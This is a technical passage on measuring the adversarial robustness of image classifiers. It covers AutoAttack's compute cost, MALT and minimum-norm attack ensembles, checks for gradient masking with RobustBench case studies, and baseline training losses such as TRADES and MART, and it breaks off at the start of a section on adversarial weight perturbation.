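AutoAttack first runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss, then nine times with the targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. It then runs targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) on the same nine classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, rather than raising a loss inside the permitted region. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat. The untargeted version of FAB requires the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation for a thousand classes. Finally, AutoAttack runs Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, so it can succeed where gradients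 are useless.

Each attack skips images that an earlier attack has already broken. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) add up the passes used on an image that survives all four attacks. They count forward and backward passes separately, so one forward-backward pass counts as two.

| Attack | Wrong classes targeted | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
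|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | none | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD, DLR | 9 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB | 9 | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | none | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

AutoAttack needs at most 200 passes for an image on which the first attack succeeds, but 9,727 for one that withstands every attack, so the total for a model depends mainly on how many images withstand them all. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the average number of passes per image under ℓ∞. It was 2,794 for an ImageNet model with 27.7% robust accuracy and 5,347 for one with 53.9%. In the second case, images that withstood every attack account for about 5,243 of the 5,347 passes (53.9% of 9,727). The average was 192 for a CIFAR-10 model with no robust accuracy.

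By these figures, an evaluation takes an average of roughly 100 passes per image, plus about 97 for each percentage point of robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 WRN-70-16 at 42.67%, that is about 4,250 passes per image, or 42.5 million for the 10,000 test images. One epoch of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images takes 1.1 million passes, counted the same way. An AutoAttack evaluation of this model therefore takes about as many passes as 39 epochs of training.

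### Nine wrong classes out of 999

Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks show how much the targets matter when there are many classes.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.23 | 33.02 | 31.66 | 28.48 | 28.74 | 34.26 | 28.42 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.83 | 20.57 | 20.25 | 18.98 | 19.24 | 23.57 | 18.95 |
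| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 63.4 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |

*Accuracy in %, under ℓ∞ at 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.*

Switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowers robust accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points, even though the untargeted attack had five random starts. This is probably because the untargeted loss always uses whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. If no permitted change can make that class the top prediction, the attack may waste all its steps on it, while the nine targeted runs have to try other classes. On these models, the other three attacks together lower robust accuracy by at most another 0.1 points beyond targeted APGD.

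Doldo and colleagues argue that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, but all the APGD figures they report use the untargeted cross-entropy loss. They say the DLR loss made only a marginal difference. On the CIFAR-100 WRN-70-16, robust accuracy was 48.19% under PGD, 48.41% under APGD and 42.67% under AutoAttack. On the two CIFAR-100 models that blend several networks, PGD reduced accuracy by about 11 points more than APGD did, and AutoAttack reduced it by another 5 to 6 points. Their experiment shows that APGD's step-size rule isn't always an improvement, but an evaluator who stops at untargeted PGD will seriously overrate the robustness of CIFAR-100 models.

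The gap may be smaller on recent ImageNet models. Doldo and colleagues report robust accuracy under PGD within one percentage point of RobustBench's figure for four of the five models they test. The comparison is approximate because their iteration counts correspond to all 50,000 validation images, while RobustBench uses 5,000.

Targeting nine classes leaves 90 wrong classes untried on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet. Targeting every wrong class with APGD would take 19,800 passes per surviving image on CIFAR-100 and 199,800 on ImageNet, so the evaluator has to choose which classes to target. AutoAttack picks the wrong classes with the highest logits, but a high logit doesn't mean a class is easy to reach.

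### Choosing targets by distance

MALT, the method proposed by Melamed and colleagues, also takes into account how quickly the attacker can close the gap between two logits. For each candidate class $j$ it computes

$$s_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

and attacks the classes with the smallest $s_j$. The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap shrinks as the image moves in the best direction. For a linear classifier, $s_j$ is exactly the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary with class $j$.

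The earlier logits (6, 4, 1, −2) illustrate the difference. The correct class leads the others by 2, 5 and 8. If the corresponding gradient differences have norms of 0.5, 2.5 and 1, the distances are 4, 2 and 8, so the third class is the best target even though the second has a much higher logit.

MALT computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-100. It then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine best-scoring classes, stopping at the first success. An image that withstands every attack requires 100 backward passes for the scores and 1,800 passes for the attacks. The total of 1,900 is about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727. The measured speed-up was 4.9 to 5.2 times on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times on CIFAR-100, where more images are misclassified early in the attack and AutoAttack itself needs less computation.

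| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Additional images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 with generated data | 42.67 | 42.66 | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 with generated data | 38.83 | 38.79 | 4 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 from 2020 | 36.88 | 36.81 | 7 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90 | 59.84 | 3 of 5,000 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88 | 58.82 | 3 of 5,000 |

*Robust accuracy in %.*

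On all nine models that Melamed and colleagues tested, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. RobustBench now lists MALT's results as the best known figures for the first two models in the table, at 42.66% and 38.77%. The second figure is two images lower than in the paper, which random starting points could explain. No ranking changed, but the WRN-28-10's lead over the next entry shrank from 0.11 to 0.05 points.

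Some of the extra successes came from classes that AutoAttack would never have tried. On two ImageNet images, MALT succeeded with the classes that had the 18th and 52nd highest logits. But such images are so rare that choosing targets by logit barely affects the published figures for these models. MALT's main benefit is that it needs less compute than AutoAttack.

Both methods could still miss adversarial examples, since MALT also attacks only nine classes. When Melamed and colleagues scored all of ImageNet's classes for the Swin-L instead of 100, the robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. This suggests that 100 candidates are enough, but it doesn't show whether attacking only nine of them is enough.

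The distance formula is also only a rough guide for real networks. Its proof covers linear classifiers and ℓ2 changes, while all the tests used ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, the exact formula for a linear classifier would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient differences. Melamed and colleagues found that gradients change little in random directions but noticeably more in adversarial ones. They suspect that networks are least linear around the images that are hardest to attack, where a better choice of target would matter most. Because MALT relies entirely on gradients, it can't replace Square Attack against a defence that makes gradients uninformative.

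### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so one run yields the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Scionis and colleagues combine several such attacks and let the evaluator choose the number of passes.

Scionis and colleagues use a pool of seven attacks, not all of which work under every norm. One is a version of APGD that shrinks its permitted region after each success and widens it after each failure. Each attack can run from five random starting points or target any of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The reference for each image is the smallest change found by any attack in the pool. They then build an ensemble step by step on 17 models, each time giving more passes to the attack that most reduces the gap between the estimated curve and the reference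 per pass. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and test the three ensembles on 13 other models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each.

The table shows four of those 13 models, labelled by the first author of the paper each one comes from.

| Model and norm | AutoAttack | AutoAttack's passes per image | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
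| CIFAR-10, Wang, ℓ∞ | 67.8 | 6,691 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, Singh, ℓ∞ | 53.0 | 5,244 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom, ℓ∞ | 32.2 | 3,244 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang, ℓ2 | 71.1 | 7,006 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet, Singh, ℓ2 | 31.4 | 3,196 | 28.9 | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz, ℓ2 | 20.3 | 2,204 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 |

*Robust accuracy in %. The ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet; the ℓ2 limits are 0.5 and 3.0.*

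AutoAttack remains slightly stronger under ℓ∞. The 12,000-pass ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 models and was 0.2 points behind on average. This may be partly because the ensemble uses only 100 passes for targeted runs, and 12 of the 17 models used to build it were for CIFAR-10, which has few wrong classes to target.

Under ℓ2, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, even with 4,000 passes. The average improvement at 12,000 passes was 1.5 points, and the largest in the table was 4.8. The biggest gains were on ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Evaluating such a model with AutoAttack may therefore overestimate its ℓ2 robustness by several points.

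AutoAttack stops running on an image once it has caused a misclassification, while a minimum-norm ensemble uses all its passes on every image to search for a smaller change. For robust accuracy at a single ε under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, AutoAttack needs fewer passes than the 12,000-pass ensemble and is usually a little more accurate. The ensemble is more efficient for a whole curve, because AutoAttack would need a separate run at each ε. Scionis and colleagues report that the ensemble's curve was at least as close to the reference as AutoAttack's on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞. However, they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between ten values of ε, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve bends upwards.

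More passes can only lower a minimum-norm estimate, so an evaluator can sometimes stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's after 12,000, it will still be below after 12,000. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which stopping early saves two thirds of the computation. The rule shows which model is more robust under this ensemble, but a stronger attack could lower the older model's curve and reverse the ranking. Scionis and colleagues have not tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100, where untargeted attacks fall furthest behind AutoAttack.

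## Checking whether the measured robustness is inflated

Gradient masking is a common reason why measured robustness is too high. The defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy rises while the network stays as vulnerable as before. A few checks that take little compute catch many such cases, but not all. One model held the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack but lost its whole advantage under an attack adapted to it.

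### How gradient masking arises

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255) before the network sees it. A value of 105 still rounds to 102 after a small change, so its gradient is exactly zero, as it is for nearly every other value in the image, and PGD has no direction to step in. But raising a value from 110 to 111 changes the network's input from 102 to 119, so an attacker who knows the thresholds can turn a change of 1 into a change of 17.

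Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They describe defences that use operations that break the gradient, such as rounding, defences that add randomness, which changes the gradient from run to run, and defences with very long computations, which make the gradient vanish or explode. An overconfident network can also have masked gradients, because the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

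Gradient masking can be unintentional. Training against single-step attacks can curve the loss surface so that one large step misses nearby adversarial examples, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

### Four checks

Each of these checks compares results whose order the evaluator knows in advance if the attack is working.

1. Run FGSM, then PGD with many steps. The longer attack should break more images, as it did on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. If FGSM does better, the gradients are leading the longer attack astray.
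2. Run an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, and try adversarial images made on a different model. A white-box attack should do at least as well, because the attacker knows more. If it doesn't, the gradients are hiding adversarial examples.
3. Raise ε far beyond the benchmark's limit. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label. True robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 or 0.1% on ImageNet, and should normally be zero. A higher figure means that the attack is failing.
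4. Add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. If it keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high. The cause may be a rough loss surface rather than missing gradients, but the published number is wrong either way.

A model that passes all four checks may still be less robust than it appears. Flat accuracy in the last check is especially weak evidence of robustness, because PGD can cycle through the same perturbed images for hundreds of steps.

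The k-Winners-Take-All defence failed two of the checks. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the ranking of the activations changes. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction, on top of what the white-box attacks achieved. They reran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites a separate adaptive evaluation that reduced another model with the same defence to 0.16% robust accuracy.

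Plots of the attack's progress are a poor substitute for these comparisons. Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) recorded PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. This is a small study on an easy dataset, but it is a reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as proof that an attack has worked.

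### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

The best-known case of inflated robustness on ImageNet is *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the logits of an image and its attacked version together. It reported 27.9% accuracy under a targeted PGD attack at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. At the time, this looked like the first substantial robustness on ImageNet at such a large ε.

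Later that year Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a model the developers had released. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they report 0.6% accuracy under the same threat model, and their attack produced its target label on 98.6% of images. They used standard PGD with many more steps. Their plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, which would explain why a short run stalled. The fourth check would have exposed the problem before publication.

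### What RobustBench admits, flags and corrects

Croce and colleagues try to keep masked models off the leaderboard with three restrictions, which closely match the causes of masking.

- The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Otherwise the evaluator has to use gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real network forwards but puts a smooth stand-in for the blocking operation into the gradient calculation. Someone has to choose the stand-in for each defence, so the method is hard to standardise.
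- The forward pass must be deterministic. Attackers usually average gradients over many random draws, but this isn't always enough. A randomised model can also label the same image differently on two runs, which changes what robust accuracy means.
- The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive, and attacks on these defences usually need losses designed by hand.

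Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard against some kinds of defence, but they preferred a trustworthy ranking to one that included every defence. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard attack appears.

For admitted models, AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. The k-Winners-Take-All result prompted this rule. On 10,000 images, the threshold is 20 additional misclassified images, which an ordinary adversarially trained network rarely reaches. The warning automates part of the second check, so it can miss a defence that also hinders Square Attack.

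The leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result in one column and the "best known" robust accuracy in another, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. Since every valid attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, the second column is the one to quote.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, propose an operator that anyone can add to a finished robust model without retraining it. For each channel of features inside the network, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set. The operator then acts on each feature $a$ just before the activation function:

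$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. Collecting the statistics took 102 seconds on CIFAR-10 for a RaWRN-70-16, so a real gain in robustness would have taken almost no time compared with adversarial training.

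With $\mu = 0.50$, $\sigma = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the operator replaces every value between 0.45 and 0.55 with 0.50. A feature at 0.53 therefore has a gradient of zero, even though pushing it to 0.56 would make the output jump from 0.50 to 0.56. Amini and colleagues knew that the operator blocks gradients. They waited until after training to add it, partly because it would have stopped the network from learning. They argued that the gain in robustness was still real, and supported this with two tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

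In the first case, the operator with $\alpha = 0.20$ raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. But Square Attack was far weaker on this network than APGD, which reduced accuracy to 50.37% with the operator in place. An improvement against the weaker attack is weak evidence of better worst-case robustness. The operator may also hinder Square Attack directly, since a random search gets no feedback from changes that the operator erases.

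In the second test, they adapted a 50-step PGD attack by penalising changes to features that the operator would block. This lowered accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, two points above the unmodified network's 51.56%. The adapted attack was more than three points weaker than ordinary APGD on the same model. The cross-entropy part of its gradient still vanished at the operator, and the penalty made the attack less likely to push blocked features past the threshold, where they would have had an effect.

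RobustBench now lists results from APGD with BPDA, which restores the missing gradients:

| Base model | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA | Apparent gain | Change under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.11 | −0.42 |

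*Robust accuracy in % at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255; changes in percentage points.*

All three gains became losses. The loss on the RaWRN-70-16 is 213 images out of 10,000, which is more than two standard errors regardless of how much the two models' errors overlap. The CIFAR-100 loss is only 42 images, so the operator may have no effect there.

The usual warning signs would probably not have revealed this. On the ResNet-18, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, to 13.41% at 16/255. Amini and colleagues found APGD's results almost equal to AutoAttack's, so Square Attack added little and AutoAttack's warning was unlikely to appear. Their way of choosing $\alpha$ may have increased the masking. They searched for the value that gave the highest robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged, and if masking raises the measured accuracy, such a search favours values that mask more.

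Bunzel, writing in July 2026, still cites the old figure of 75.28% and calls the MeanSparse WRN-94-16 the most robust CIFAR-10 model, although the leaderboard ranks it below its base model. Amini and colleagues' claimed increase from 59.56% to 62.12% for a Swin-L on ImageNet is equally doubtful because it comes from the same unadapted evaluation.

### A transferred attack on a neural ODE

A second reversal on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard needed no new gradient calculation. A 2021 defence adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically, to an adversarially trained WRN-70-16. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, nearly five points above the base model's 66.56%. Combining AutoAttack with images that APGD had generated against the base model lowered the defence's robust accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the base model's.

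Attacks transferred from the base network are a suitable test for any defence built on top of an existing network. The defended model and the base network share most of their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the base network provides usable gradients even if the added part does not.

### Numerical precision and shortened attacks

Running the evaluation in 16-bit arithmetic, as many people do with large networks to save memory and time, can also weaken an attack. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) found in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* that 32-bit evaluation gave significantly stronger attacks at 4/255 on versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. They give no figures for the difference, but they used 32-bit arithmetic for every model they compared.

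They don't explain the effect, but very small gradients are a likely cause. The common 16-bit format rounds any number below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, while 32-bit numbers can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁵. An ℓ∞ attack leaves a pixel unchanged when its gradient rounds to zero. Comparing a new model evaluated in 16-bit with published 32-bit results therefore favours the new model. The simplest fix is to run the network and the attack in 32-bit, even if training used 16-bit.

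A result labelled "AutoAttack" may also come from only part of the attack. Waseda and colleagues ran only its two APGD losses, on 1,000 images per dataset. This leaves out Square Attack, so the reliability warning could not appear. One fine-tuned CLIP model, TGA-ZSR, kept 31.1% accuracy on ImageNet under this shortened AutoAttack, 17.3% under ten-step PGD and 0.2% under an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, all at 4/255. An ensemble should reduce accuracy at least as much as ten-step PGD does. The runs may have used different weights or settings, since the model's clean accuracy is 83.4% in the first result and about 70% in the others, but the 31.1% figure is not safe to quote in either case.

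### Standardised or adaptive evaluation

The main argument for a fixed attack is that it treats every model alike and doesn't depend on the skill or motives of the person running it. Developers have a poor record of attacking their own defences. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who broke many defences whose papers already included an adaptive evaluation. The ResNet-18 tests of MeanSparse are a later example. Voluntary attacks by outsiders are not enough either, because RobustML, an earlier project that relied on them entirely, received too few to give a current picture of the field.

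Advocates of adaptive attacks argue that no standard procedure can anticipate every new component, and that researchers who keep whatever scores well under AutoAttack will sometimes keep designs that obstruct the attack without making the model more robust. However, adaptive results are harder to compare, because a model that attracted a determined attacker will look worse than an equally weak model that nobody examined.

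RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table gives a rough idea of when the choice matters. Of its 98 robust models, 16 have a best known figure below AutoAttack's. Eleven of these are conventional adversarially trained networks whose developers ran an extra targeted attack, and the difference is never more than 0.13 points. The other five all have unusual components:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference |
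|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS (nonlinear mixture of two networks) | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 |
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 |

*Robust accuracy in %; differences in percentage points.*

The remaining 82 models have no lower figure, but for many of them this may only be because nobody has looked for one. Still, the pattern supports using AutoAttack alone to rank conventional networks and requiring an adaptive attack for any model that adds an unusual operation when it classifies an image. If the model extends an existing robust network, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a transferred attack from the base model and an APGD run with BPDA through the added part. At least one of these two attacks was enough to reverse the claimed gain for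 each of the three MeanSparse models and the neural ODE.

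## Training losses used as baselines

To show that a new training method is an improvement, its developers need a baseline, a model that they trained with an established method and attacked in the same way. The usual baselines are plain PGD training and two losses derived from it, TRADES and MART. Papers often add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and a 2024 loss called IKL now has the best CIFAR-100 results on one popular network. The differences between these methods are often smaller than the effect of a routine setting such as weight decay, so a carelessly trained baseline can make an ordinary method look like an improvement.

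### Plain PGD training and TRADES

Plain PGD training uses only the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big).$$

This loss has no weight to tune.

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right until the attacker changes them. Their loss has one term for each part:

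$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacked prediction $p'$ has moved from the clean prediction $p$. The attack maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The weight update uses both the clean and the attacked image, so training with a ten-step attack takes about 12 passes per image, compared with 11 for plain PGD training.

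Suppose there are three classes, the first one is correct, and two networks give these predictions for the same image:

| | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | CE, clean | KL | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.357 | 0.208 | 0.565 | 1.608 |
| Network B | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.48, 0.37, 0.15) | 0.598 | 0.012 | 0.610 | 0.670 |

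Network A is more confident than network B on the clean image, but the attack changes A's prediction, while B's stays correct. The TRADES loss is lower for A when β = 1 and lower for B when β = 6, and the two losses are equal at about β = 1.2.

The gradients show how a large β reduces clean accuracy. For network A, the cross-entropy term has a derivative of −0.30 with respect to the clean logit of the correct class, so training on that term alone would raise the logit. The KL term's derivative is +0.246, because making the clean prediction less confident is one way to bring the two predictions together. The logit still rises with β = 1 but falls with β = 6, where the KL term contributes +1.48.

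Zhang and colleagues measured the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at ε = 0.031 under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β in TRADES from 1 to 2 raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. A new method with higher clean accuracy than TRADES at β = 6 and similar robust accuracy may therefore be no better than TRADES at a smaller β, so a fair comparison includes TRADES at several values of β.

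Zhang and colleagues ran this sweep only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy hardly changed on MNIST. They also won a 2018 competition on Tiny-ImageNet with TRADES, but the organisers scored entries by the average ℓ2 size of the changes that black-box attacks needed to fool a model. That average can't be converted into robust accuracy at a fixed ε.

### MART and IKL

Wang and colleagues introduced MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) in 2020. It attacks the image as plain PGD training does, then minimises

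$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

$$\mathrm{BCE} = -\log p'_y - \log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y} p'_k\big).$$

MART's boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The factor $1-p_y$ gives the KL term more weight on images for which the network assigns the correct class a low probability $p_y$ even without an attack. The factor is 0.30 for Network A's image, where $p_y = 0.70$, and 0.05 for an image with $p_y = 0.95$. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses λ = 6 and attributes that value to the original MART paper. Training with MART takes about as much compute as training with TRADES.

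MART's lead depends on the attack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports these results for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Loss | Clean | 20-step PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.07 | 56.10 | 61.40 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 61.10 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 58.90 | 51.10 | 54.23 |

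Without AWP, MART has the highest robust accuracy under PGD, by more than 2 points, but the lowest under AutoAttack. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, is about 5 points weaker than PGD against the other two models but almost as strong against MART's. PGD therefore gains unusually little from using MART's gradients, which is a mild warning sign of gradient masking. A paper that reports only PGD results will overrate MART, whether MART is the baseline or part of the new method.

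IKL modifies the KL term of TRADES. Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, start from the fact that this term sends different gradients to the clean and attacked predictions. Write $\Delta_{jk} = z_j - z_k$ for the difference between two clean logits and $\Delta'_{jk}$ for the same difference on the attacked image. The KL divergence has the same gradients as

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_i p_i \log p'_i ,$$

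provided that training treats $p_jp_k$ and $\Delta'_{jk}$ as constants in the first sum and $p_i$ as a constant in the second. The first sum then moves only the clean logits (it produces the +0.246 in the earlier example), and the second moves only the attacked ones. IKL makes two changes to the first sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IKL}} = \frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k} \bar p_j\, \bar p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2 \;-\; b\sum_i p_i \log p'_i .$$

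IKL lets gradients from the squared differences reach the attacked logits too, and it computes the weights from $\bar p$, the average prediction for the image's class, instead of the prediction for that one image. The average changes less when the network gets an individual image wrong. Both changes use logits that TRADES already computes, so IKL needs no extra forward-backward passes, but it has two coefficients to tune, $a$ and $b$.

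### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, as training goes on, but adversarially trained networks can get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR for 200 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They named this robust overfitting.

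| Dataset and network | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

*Accuracy in % under ℓ∞ attacks, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images.*

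On CIFAR, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy will keep the wrong checkpoint. The ImageNet result is less clear. Rice and colleagues continued training a model released by another group, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 points, which suggests that the long extra training had become unstable overall.

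Robust accuracy can also decline late in training with methods other than plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of the same schedule on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent the decline and gave lower peaks. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still declined afterwards.

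The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and used the results to choose a checkpoint of a PreActResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set itself. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the passes needed for training, so avoiding the extra computation is no reason to select on test images. Without early stopping, cutout, which masks parts of training images, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends images, reached 50.9%. Only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping alone.

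Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one gives the new method an advantage of about 7 points on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18 from Rice and colleagues, the only plain PGD entry from their paper, at 18.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. This model is probably an overfitted final checkpoint, which makes it a poor baseline for a method that uses early stopping. Its clean accuracy of 53.83% is closer to the value at the end of training (54.1%) than at the best checkpoint (52.7%). Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy as 20.57% under cross-entropy APGD, which also fits the final checkpoint's 21.4% under PGD far better than the best checkpoint's 28.1%.

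### AWP, weight averaging and label smoothing

AWP attacks the weights as well as the images. For each layer $l$, it looks for a change $v_l$ to the weights $\theta_l$ that raises the loss on the whole batch:

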